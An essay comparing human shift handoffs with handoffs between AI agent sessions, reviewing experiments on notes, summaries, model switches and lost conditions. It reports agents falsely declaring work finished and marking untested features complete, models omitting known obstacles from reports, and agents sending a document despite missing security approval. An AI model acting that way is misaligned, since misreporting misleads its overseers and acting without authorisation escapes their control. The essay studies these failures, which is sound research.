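|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the briefing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Examines the evidence in one job out of four | 15 | 11 | 96 |
| Examines it every time and acts alone | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Examines it every time and discusses any disagreement | 50 | 9 | 59 |

The result depends on how often the outgoing worker is wrong. If she had misjudged only 50 of the 1,000 jobs, a newcomer who acted alone would leave about 68 wrong, which is worse than accepting all her judgments. With discussion, about 35 would be wrong. Independent checking therefore helps most where mistakes are common, as in the early diagnosis of a confusing illness, and may do harm where the first worker is nearly always right.

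These numbers are a reason for a doctor to read the test results before she hears the diagnosis. She can then form her own view and use the briefing to find out what she has missed. An experiment could measure the difference by giving doctors the same set of cases, some with a wrong diagnosis. Half the doctors would hear the diagnosis before they saw the results and half afterwards, and the researchers would count both the mistakes the doctors caught and the correct diagnoses they abandoned.

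To improve on the first doctor's work, the newcomer needs the results themselves, because a summary reflects the first doctor's choice of what matters. Robert Wears, who studied handoffs in emergency departments, recommends in Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* that both people look at the same document, such as a short sheet of things to check that night. This should help them avoid omissions, but if the sheet is wrong, both will have the same wrong information.

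Checking also takes time, which most workers don't have at the end of a shift. Relias Media recommends paying the outgoing emergency doctor for an extra hour and scheduling doctors' and nurses' shift changes at different times.

Good manners can also discourage a newcomer from checking. An ambulance dispatcher in Toronto said it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over. If even that can give offence, a junior doctor may well not question a senior colleague's diagnosis. Asking how somebody knows something is easier if everybody has to ask it at every handoff.

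Undiagnosed problems are the hardest to hand over. Mission control staff once put off a handoff for several hours because they had not worked out what was wrong with a power unit. The outgoing team knew the most about the fault, so letting them go would have been risky. But a team that has spent a whole shift without finding the answer is also the most likely to need a new idea. In that situation it makes sense to bring the next team in early and keep the first one there.

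## What have experiments on chains of AI agents measured?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses its next step. On a long job, the record of what it has done outgrows the context window, and another session may have to carry on. *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, who arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

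A published summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists what went wrong. Some agents tried to do the whole job at once and filled their context windows, leaving half-written code and no notes. Agents in later sessions saw how much already existed and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them.

AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes Anthropic's remedy. The first session turns the request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests, and creates a progress file, a setup script and a version history of the code. Each later session begins by reviewing progress. A signature on the blank work card in Houston would have served the same purpose. *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that Anthropic's method is not really a shift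 handoff, because the first session sets the terms for all the others.

Anthropic also advises agents to write down failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions otherwise repeat them. Programmers often take this knowledge with them when they leave. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents, using tests and a progress record, built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. So a chain of sessions can finish a large job, though nobody knows how much work the handoffs added.

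### Resets that one model needed and the next did not

When the context window fills, developers can compact the conversation by replacing its older part with a summary, so the same session can continue. They can also use a context reset, a complete handover that ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff note.

In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic's Labs team described how this choice changed from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". (Chan's emergency doctors also did less near the end of a shift.) Compaction did not fully fix this, so the engineers used resets, which added time and complexity. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the whole job in one session. With Opus 4.6 he also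 stopped dividing the job into single features, and the agent building the program worked coherently for over two hours.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. Neither account gives figures for the same job with and without resets, so the saving from removing them is unknown. But a measurement of handoffs between agents may go out of date with the next model.

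*Scaling Managed Agents* also explains that any summary is risky because it is hard to know which details a later step will need. Anthropic's service therefore keeps a full log of the session outside the context window, and the agent can look things up in it.

### What the next agent has to find out again

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that check whether a repair works. They stopped it after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test, if there was one, which gave 181 handoffs. A successor then continued from the files as the first agent left them, with one of four kinds of briefing. The first agent was always Qwen, and the successor was Qwen, Gemma or Devstral, all of which anyone can download. The table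 gives the share of handoffs after which the code passed the tests, with the median number of recorded events (actions and their results) in brackets.

| Successor receives the files and | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| The full record of the first agent's work | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| A free-form summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
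| A note with fixed fields | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

Any briefing reduced the number of events by between 20% and 59%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma they could be due to chance with either kind of note. Most of the loss was therefore time spent reconstructing what the first agent had done, like the reverse engineering that developers in Robillard's study described after a colleague left.

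The fixed fields did no better than the free summary. This is consistent with the I-PASS results, because I-PASS replaced whatever busy doctors happened to mention, while in this experiment a model wrote the free summary from a complete log.

KC and Budathoki's figures also show that an uninformed successor can undo finished work. At 61 of the 181 handoffs the code was already correct, and the successor only had to leave it working. Devstral ended with correct code 62 times when it had only the files. Every model completed at least 13.6% of the 110 unfinished jobs, so at least 15 of Devstral's successes were among those. At most 47 came from the other handoffs, so Devstral must have broken at least 14 of the 61 repairs that were already correct.

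The gains were largest after a failed test, at 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. But there were only 31 such handoffs, so these gains amount to four extra tasks for Qwen and six for Devstral. The main experiment also has no uninterrupted agent for comparison, so it can rank briefings but can't measure the total loss from a handoff.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) does include the full history. In 739 of its 1,039 tasks, a model takes over an unfinished conversation, a series of operations in a simulated order service, or a coding job on which it only has to report progress. For example, if the previous agent has already changed a customer's address, the model should notice this, because changing it again would be an error much like ordering the same blood test twice. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which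 the model met every requirement. The first two briefings are equally long.

| Receiving model | Last part of the conversation | Structured note | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 |

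The structured note closed between about half and four-fifths of the gap between a recent excerpt and the full history. This result probably overstates the note's benefit. In the coding jobs, only the model that wrote the structured notes knew in advance which fields the final report needed. Li and colleagues also kept only tasks that depended on earlier history. Even with the full history, the models failed 42% to 58% of the tasks, so much of the difficulty did not come from lost information.

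With the structured note, Kimi K2 completed more tasks perfectly, but its average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100. The note evidently helped the model on some tasks and misled it on others.

### Notes written from notes

A chain of handoffs can lose more information than a single handoff, because each worker summarises the previous worker's summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games that have hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player must work out that two of the lamps display the right settings for the dials. Each attempt, called a life, scores up to five marks. The layout changes every time, so only the rules are worth passing on.

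Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them with eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from the one before. Models given the designer's own 300-character summary of the rules scored at least 4.6 marks, so that is enough space. The table gives average marks over the last four lives, and the final column gives the share of the single agent's gain from experience that the chain did not achieve.

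| Model | No information | Chain of eight | One agent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

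Two further versions of the chain show where the loss arose. In the first, each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the record of every earlier life. In the second, each agent received all the records instead of a note. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the ordinary chain scored 1.65, the chain whose note writers could read every record 3.47, the chain with full records 4.29 and the single agent 4.24. Changing the agent therefore caused no measurable loss. About 70% of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note instead of the full records, and the rest came from the 300-character limit. Writing notes from notes accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

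The notes mostly kept the facts they had and gained few new ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. A wrong fact stayed wrong 60% of the time and was corrected 16% of the time. Some rules can be seen only over several lives, and the evidence from any one life looks like a meaningless detail, so the writer leaves it out.

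This explains why the loss depended on difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in games that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks in games that it needed more than four lives to solve or never solved. NASA's mission controllers seem to have understood this when they postponed a handoff because they had not yet diagnosed a faulty power unit.

Telling the writer to record evidence, revise the old note or keep a list of open questions helped little. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped much more, increasing the ordinary chain's score on the ten hardest-hit games from 1.65 to 3.83.

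The 70% figure is probably too high. Picking the games with the largest loss favors those where the ordinary chain was unlucky, and any other version of the chain would look better on those games. Over all 56 games, letting the writer read the records recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 60%. The games are also artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in real work.

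An experiment on real code gives some support. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, gave a DeepSeek agent a compact summary of its progress at every step and kept its original observations in an archive. When the agent could also retrieve the observations behind work it had already finished, for instance after a test failed, it solved 86.9% of 150 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 80.0% when it could not, and used about the same amount of text. The agent was continuing its own work, so this is evidence about summaries rather than about changing workers.

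### When a stronger or weaker model takes over

Many coding tools let a user switch models in the middle of a task, either to a stronger model when a cheap one is doing badly or to a cheaper one once the hard part is done. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of switch on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The switches came at seven points in roughly the first half of a typical run. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

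| | Claude, weak to strong | GPT, weak to strong | Claude, strong to weak | GPT, strong to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Takeover with the full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Takeover with a summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Takeover with the edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

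The results for one model alone differ between columns because Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

The strong models did better without the weak model's record. Sol closed 84% of the gap between the two GPT models when it had only the files, but 36% when it also read Luna's record. For Opus the figures were 64% and 47%, a difference of only about three points in tasks solved. The record helped when the weaker model took over. Haiku closed 50% of the gap with Opus's record and 28% without it, and Luna closed 79% with Sol's record and 53% without it.

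This fits the invented example of 1,000 jobs in the previous section, where independent checking was worthwhile only if the first worker was wrong often enough. The successor agents in KC and Budathoki's experiment also benefited from the full record, probably because the first agent was not much weaker than they were.

Even when given only the files, the strong models did slightly worse than they did alone, perhaps because the weak model's edits were still there. Ganz and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of discarding the weak model's work and starting again. For Claude, restarting with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including Haiku's wasted work, and solved 79.2%. Continuing with the full record cost $1.61 and solved 69.2%. For GPT, continuing was cheaper ($0.36 against $0.51) but solved far fewer tasks. The evidence from hospitals and cockpits doesn't cover the option of restarting,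 which is open to a programmer but not to a surgical team partway through an operation.

### A condition that turns into a remark

A handoff can mention every fact without conveying how much each one matters, as when two doctors understand "stable" differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, looked for this in 1,296 simulated runs of a set of office tasks, using different models and kinds of handoff. In a typical task, someone wants to send a document to an outside company, but security approval is missing. One agent reads the full rules and correctly identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop. A second agent writes the handoff, and a third, which can't see the rules, decides what to do.

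When the handoff repeated the original condition in full, the condition always kept its force and no agent took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the matter for someone else to settle, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of handoffs, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. With several simulated rounds of summarising, the condition lost its force in 97.2% of handoffs, but the agent took the forbidden action in only 31.9%. In one example from the study, the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, so the last agent knows about it but asks to send the document anyway.

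These rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Several of the experimental setups were designed to pressure the writer, and the last agent was told to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats. But in a separate comparison, all 48 ordinary handoffs weakened the condition, and 54.2% ended in the forbidden action.

Sun, Wang and colleagues ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two agents, which took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers put back the instruction to stop, the details of the missing approval and who could grant it, and a safe alternative. In a related test, marking the action as blocked was enough on its own to prevent it, but 73.4% of agents still took the forbidden action when the handoff only stated what was missing. I-PASS makes a similar distinction by including an action list as well as a summary.

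Telling the last agent to check for authorisation before acting also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, without any repair to the handoff. But the damage remained in the text and could mislead a later agent that lacked the instruction. A study that counted only bad outcomes would have missed this damage, just as studies of deaths miss most omissions on hospital wards.

### Does a clean context catch more mistakes?

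Relief anaesthetists sometimes noticed errors that their colleagues had missed. None of these experiments directly tests for the same benefit among agents. A direct test would have to stop an agent partway, continue the work both in the same session and in a fresh one with the same model and information, and count the mistakes each corrected.

In Liu's chain with full records, fresh agents read the screens and actions but not the earlier player's reasoning, much like a doctor who reads the test results before hearing the diagnosis. On the ten games where GPT-6 Astra lost most, these agents scored 0.49 marks more than the agent that had played through those games (interval 0.01 to 1.00). The interval only just excludes zero, and the other two models tested showed no clear difference.

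The best practical evidence comes from Rajasekaran's work at Anthropic. Agents that judged their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, so he had a separate agent judge the program by clicking through it as a user would. He tested this system against a single agent on one request, to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's controls, while the system's game worked. In a later project to build a music program, the judging agent found that the recording button did nothing and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

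The comparison used one request for each project, and the system with the judge cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. That system also included a third agent that planned the work, so the judge may not explain all of the improvement. Because the judge reports back to the builder, it acts as a reviewer and the job is never handed over.

A separate judge was not automatically critical either. In early runs it found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and Rajasekaran adjusted it over several rounds before he trusted its grades. With Opus 4.6, he found the judge worth its cost only for the parts of a job that the builder could not yet do reliably alone.

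## Which lessons from human shifts hold for chains of AI agents?

The experiments on agents reproduced losses familiar from hospital wards and aircraft hangars. However, successors that received the full record of earlier work did about as well as if they had done that work themselves, a result with no human counterpart. The table covers each mechanism in turn. "Weakens" means that the human finding applies only partly to agent sessions, and "reverses" means that the opposite is closer to the truth.

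| Mechanism | Between human shifts | Between agent sessions | Human finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission by the outgoing worker | Forgets an allergy or a missing valve | Leaves out obstacles, or clues it has not understood | Holds |
| Unfinished work that looks finished | A tail with no upper screws | A button with nothing behind it | Holds |
| Lost reasons | The successor undoes a deliberate choice | The same, unless the successor can search the record | Holds without a record |
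| Read-back | Reveals misunderstandings but not omissions | Probably the same | Probably holds |
| Checking the work itself | Useful, but people skip it | Useful, and cheap where tests exist | Holds |
| Fatigue | Errors rise with hours awake | Performance falls as the context fills | Weakens |
| Fresh eyes | A newcomer may doubt the first diagnosis | A copy may make the same mistake | Weakens |
| Outgoing worker goes home | Anything unsaid is lost | Designers can keep the session and reopen it | Reverses |
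| Overlap | Lets the newcomer watch and ask | Matters mainly when the situation is changing | Weakens |
| Responsibility | The newcomer answers for the patient | A session answers to nobody | Weakens |

### Omissions and false finishes

Doctors leave things out because they are rushed, tired or interrupted, but agents do so for other reasons. In Liu's games, the writer of a note often left out a clue because it had not yet worked out that the clue mattered. Agents also leave out things they know. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two new models, which were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That finding covers reports in general, but a session that leaves a blocked step out of its report may well leave it out of a handoff note too. A compulsory heading for obstacles might help with this,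 as the action list does in I-PASS, but it would not help with clues the writer has not understood.

Unfinished software can look even more complete than the Embraer's tail did. In an unplayable game that a single agent built for Rajasekaran at Anthropic, the characters appeared on the screen correctly, but the code that defined them had no working link to the code that ran the game. Nothing on the surface showed where the break was. Osmani adds in *Long-running Agents* that models asked whether they are done answer yes too often. A failing test can mark unfinished code as a strip of bright tape would have marked the unfinished tail, provided that somebody writes the test before the feature.

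A successor also needs the reasons behind what it finds. The blog flyingpenguin illustrates this with a cat that burns itself and avoids the spot afterwards, whereas a person can explain that the spot was hot because somebody had turned on the power. The cat's lesson is useless once the power is off. Anthropic does advise agents to record why an approach failed, so the blog is too harsh when it argues that Anthropic's method passes on only the cat's kind of lesson. But nothing forces a session to record the reasons, and a list of forbidden approaches without them will mislead a successor as soon as conditions change.

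### Asking the successor to prove it has understood

None of the agent experiments in the previous section tested read-back at a handoff, though Rajasekaran's system came close. Before each piece of work, the building agent proposed what it would make and how to verify it. The judging agent reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. For one piece they settled on 27 criteria. This resembles the last step of I-PASS, except that both agents stay on the job.

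Language models copy text easily, so a successor that repeats a note word for word provides very little evidence that it understood the note. Asking what it would do next, or what it would do if a certain test failed, would reveal more. For example, a successor that read "approval is missing" as a formality would probably propose sending the document. Neither question would reveal a condition that the note omitted.

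Checking the work itself catches some of what a read-back misses. Human workers, like the ambulance dispatcher in Toronto, often skip this check because they are in a hurry or afraid of seeming rude. Neither reason applies to agents, and on a software project an agent can run every test before it changes anything. But many jobs have no such tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a task was done well even after it is complete.

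### A full context instead of a tired worker

An AI agent does not tire overnight as a human worker does, but its performance falls steadily as its context window fills. Osmani calls this "context rot" and says it starts well before the window is full. Anthropic's engineers also found that models tended to lose coherence on long tasks as the window filled. Because the decline comes from the amount of text and not from the passing of time, an agent should be able to wait all night for a result without harm, but do worse after reading one enormous log file.

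The simple model of shift length still applies if errors from a full context replace errors from tiredness. The best session length is √(2H/k), where H is the number of errors per handoff and k is the rate at which performance declines. If a new model's performance declines a quarter as fast as the old one's, its best session is twice as long, even if its notes are no better. This fits with Anthropic dropping resets for Opus 4.5, although the main change there was that the newer model stopped wrapping up early.

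Agents avoid a staffing problem that hospitals face. Shorter shifts require either more doctors or more patients per doctor, and the higher patient load probably caused much of the harm in ROSTERS. A new agent session can start at once, and needs extra computing only to read the briefing and re-examine the work.

### A successor with the same blind spots

Two doctors may understand "stable" differently because they trained in different places. Sessions of the same model have had the same training, so they should misread each other less often, but they may also be wrong in the same way.

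Suppose a session gets 100 jobs out of 1,000 wrong, and its successor rechecks all 1,000. A successor of equal skill whose mistakes were independent would get about ten of those 100 wrong again. If the successor is a copy of the same model, and 60 of the mistakes come from the model's training, it will repeat those 60 and get about four of the other 40 wrong. The second check then removes about 36% of the errors instead of 90%.

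The figure of 60 is invented. The closest evidence comes from Liu's notes, where a wrong statement reappeared in the next note 60% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 49% with GPT-6 Astra. But the successors had read the wrong statement, so some of the repetition came from trusting the note rather than from a shared tendency to make the same mistake. Wrong statements made up only 6% and 4% of the facts in late notes, respectively.

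Liu also found that the two strongest models tended to lose most in the same games, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean an identical order). The losses of the four weaker models had almost no relation to theirs, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.08. Liu thinks this is because each model loses most on the games it can only just learn. Copies of one model have the same limits, so they are likely to get stuck at the same point.

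Repeated handoffs could make this worse. Theorists of iterated learning, who study what happens when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, predict that the chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. On a ward, a night doctor with different expectations may correct a diagnosis that has drifted, but copies of one AI model all start with the same expectations.

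Human colleagues are not fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same protocols. Designers of agent systems can choose how different the checker is from the builder. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. A checker that runs on a different model might also catch more mistakes.

### An outgoing worker who never goes home

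On Piper Alpha, the night operators could not look up what the day shift knew about the valve. Designers of an agent system can store everything a session read and did, as Anthropic does in its service for long-running agents. If the program running an agent crashes, a new one reads the stored log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also reread the events just before a particular moment to see what led to it. A hospital has no complete record of what the day doctor knew at six o'clock, and later that night she may be asleep or have forgotten details.

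The log still has two limits. It exists only if somebody decided to keep it. When a system replaces old messages with a summary, the messages are lost unless it has stored them elsewhere. A successor also has to know that there is something to look for. A night doctor who doesn't know that the boy in bed 12 had a rash would not search the record for one, and an agent would not search the log for an event it doesn't know about.

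The stored log also replaces most of what overlap does for air traffic controllers, as long as the situation doesn't change during the handoff. It is less useful if the agent is handling a live fault on a company's servers, because the situation may have changed since the log was written. In that case, the old session can keep working while the new one reads the log. This uses some extra computing, but no one has to stay past the end of a shift.

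Responsibility is harder to replace. An incoming doctor will have to answer for what happens to the patient, but an agent session that writes "I accept this task" faces no consequences if the task goes wrong. The Infosys team dealt with a similar gap by naming an owner for every task. For an agent's task, that owner has to be a person outside the chain.

Designers can also avoid giving sessions the authority to act. Anthropic's service protects passwords from attackers by keeping them in a separate store that code written by the agent cannot reach. A similar restriction could have stopped the last agent in the office simulations from sending the document, no matter how much the handoff had weakened the condition.

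### Colleagues or descendants?

flyingpenguin objects to the whole comparison with shifts. In the blog's view, a shift change takes place between equals who already know their job, whereas Anthropic's first session sets the rules for the rest. The blog compares this to grandparents teaching their customs to grandchildren, and argues that documents alone cannot pass on judgement. It also says that an agent's habit of declaring victory too soon is a disposition, which files and rules can only fence in.

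Some of this is persuasive. A mistake in the first session's plan reaches every later session, whereas a bad briefing on a ward affects one night. Rajasekaran kept his planning agent away from technical details because a wrong one would affect everything built afterwards. Wrapping up early also seems to have been a tendency of the model, since it largely vanished with a new model rather than a better note.

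The argument about judgement is weaker for AI agents. Recruits need an induction because they lack the judgement of the people they are joining, but each new session has the same general judgement as the one before, good or bad, and lacks only knowledge of the particular job. Shift research deals with that kind of knowledge and offers much less help with writing the first session's instructions.

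### A hundred handoffs

Most of the human studies cover one to four changes of worker. A chain of agents may have many more. Building Anthropic's C compiler took roughly 2,000 sessions, though a team of agents shared them. Suppose each handoff keeps a condition, such as "do not change the customer's data", with probability p, and nobody restores it once it is lost. The condition then survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ.

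| Chance of surviving one handoff | After 4 handoffs | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 63% | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

The first row uses the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol's notes kept a correct fact in Liu's experiment. The other two rows differ by only 3.5 percentage points after four handoffs, so a study of four handoffs that counted deaths or failed projects would probably find no difference. After 100 handoffs, the chain with the lower rate has probably lost the condition, while the other has probably kept it. Even a rate of 0.999 may be too low if there are many conditions. With 20, the chance that all are kept through 100 handoffs is about 14%.

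The formula overstates the loss of facts that a later session can rediscover. In Liu's chains, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. If notes lose 11% of the correct facts at each handoff and recover 14% of the missing ones, the share of correct facts settles at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The share in Liu's notes did level off, at about 50% from the fifth life onwards. But a session cannot rediscover a customer's instruction by examining the code, so the formula is more accurate for instructions.

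Losses do not accumulate from session to session if each session reads the condition from the original, unchanged file. If each one overlooks it 1% of the time, the hundredth session still has a 99% chance of getting it right. That is enough for a condition on the final result, such as the format of a report, because later sessions can correct a lapse. But over 100 sessions, there is a 63% chance that at least one overlooks the condition. If a single lapse would do lasting damage, as with a rule against deleting data, the system also needs a lock that prevents the action.

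### Running the same handoff twice

Handoffs are easier to study in AI agents than in hospitals, because researchers can stop an agent's session, copy its files and history, and continue from that state as often as they like, with the same session or a successor. The difficulty of the job and any trouble before the handoff are then the same in every version, so they cannot explain a difference in results. In Liu's study, for example, the single agent and the chains met the same situations in the same order. Researchers cannot repeat a case this way with people, because a doctor who treated the same patient twice would remember the first time.

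Agent experiments need many runs to separate the effect of the handoff from luck, because models choose their words partly at random and two runs from the same state will differ. Researchers also choose when to interrupt the agents. KC and Budathoki stopped them after a first edit or test result, whereas real sessions often end because the context window is full, when there is much more to pass on. Repairing a fault that comes with ready-made tests is also a narrow sample of work. The agent experiments allow sounder comparisons than the hospital studies, but their tasks are less realistic.

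Liu modelled his design on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. These chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, whereas every chain of models in Liu's study fell behind the single agent. People may write better notes than models, or what players learn in Liu's games may be harder to pass on, since each successor met a new layout and many rules took more than one life to work out. Researchers could test this directly by having people play Liu's games.

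### One long session or many short ones?

If something is lost at each handoff, a chain of short sessions may seem worse than one agent working from start to finish. How often that choice arises depends on how long a job one agent can do alone.

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a task an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. The time horizon is not the length of an agent's session, because the agent might take one hour to finish a task that takes an expert 12 hours, or might need several context windows.

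Lee reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66). METR (2026) said in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis because the best models had nearly outgrown its set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but would change their doubling rate by less than 10%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed a doubling every four months. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also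 getting harder to measure.

Agents can handle only shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do alone, and that the gap is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and none met its standard for an employee. Many real jobs are therefore still too long for an agent to finish alone in one session.

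METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps, which seems a good reason to split long jobs into short ones. But splitting alone doesn't raise the chance of finishing. If an agent's chance of success halves with every 12 hours of human work in a task, it will finish a 24-hour job 25% of the time. If the job is split into six four-hour pieces, each piece succeeds 79% of the time, but all six still succeed only 25% of the time. The gain comes from checking each piece and retrying any that fail. The table assumes that the check catches every failure and that each failed piece gets one more try.

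| Way of doing the 24-hour job | If handoffs lose nothing | If each handoff ruins 5% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One session, no checks | 25% | 25% |
| Six sessions, no checks | 25% | 19% |
| Six sessions with checks, second tries independent | 77% | 60% |
| Six sessions with checks, second tries fail 60% of the time | 45% | 35% |

In this example the checks matter much more than the handoffs. The last row shows the effect shared blind spots can have, since a second try helps little when the copy fails for the same reason. A single long session could also stop for the same six checks. If its performance did not fall as the context filled, it would succeed 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the chain, and the handoffs would account for the 17-point difference.

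That comparison makes the long session look better than it is, because a long session also has to discard some of its history. According to Osmani, even a window of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) fills up, and no window now planned would hold a 24-hour run. A long-running agent therefore compacts its history as it goes. If it writes each summary from the last one, it repeats the practice that accounted for most of the loss in Liu's chains, even though the work never changes hands. For jobs that outgrow the window, it matters most that the agent can return to the original record, which is possible in both a long session and a chain of agents. For jobs that fit in the window, a capable model does better without the handoff, as Anthropic found.

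So a chain is probably a good substitute when tests can check each piece of the work, as in much programming. It is a poor one when understanding the problem takes longer than a session, or when nobody can tell a good piece from a bad one. METR's November results suggest how common the second problem may be. When models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A check by another session of the same model would not have fixed them.

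This matters for Carlsmith's idea of rewarding a model only for its next step. The idea depends on supervisors who can recognise a good step, so it suits work that is easy to split among a chain of agents. None of the experiments trained a model this way, but they do show a difficulty for the supervisors. A person can read a 300-character note in seconds, though the notes in Liu's games passed on only part of what the agents had learned. Over a long job, the full record would soon be too long for anybody to read.
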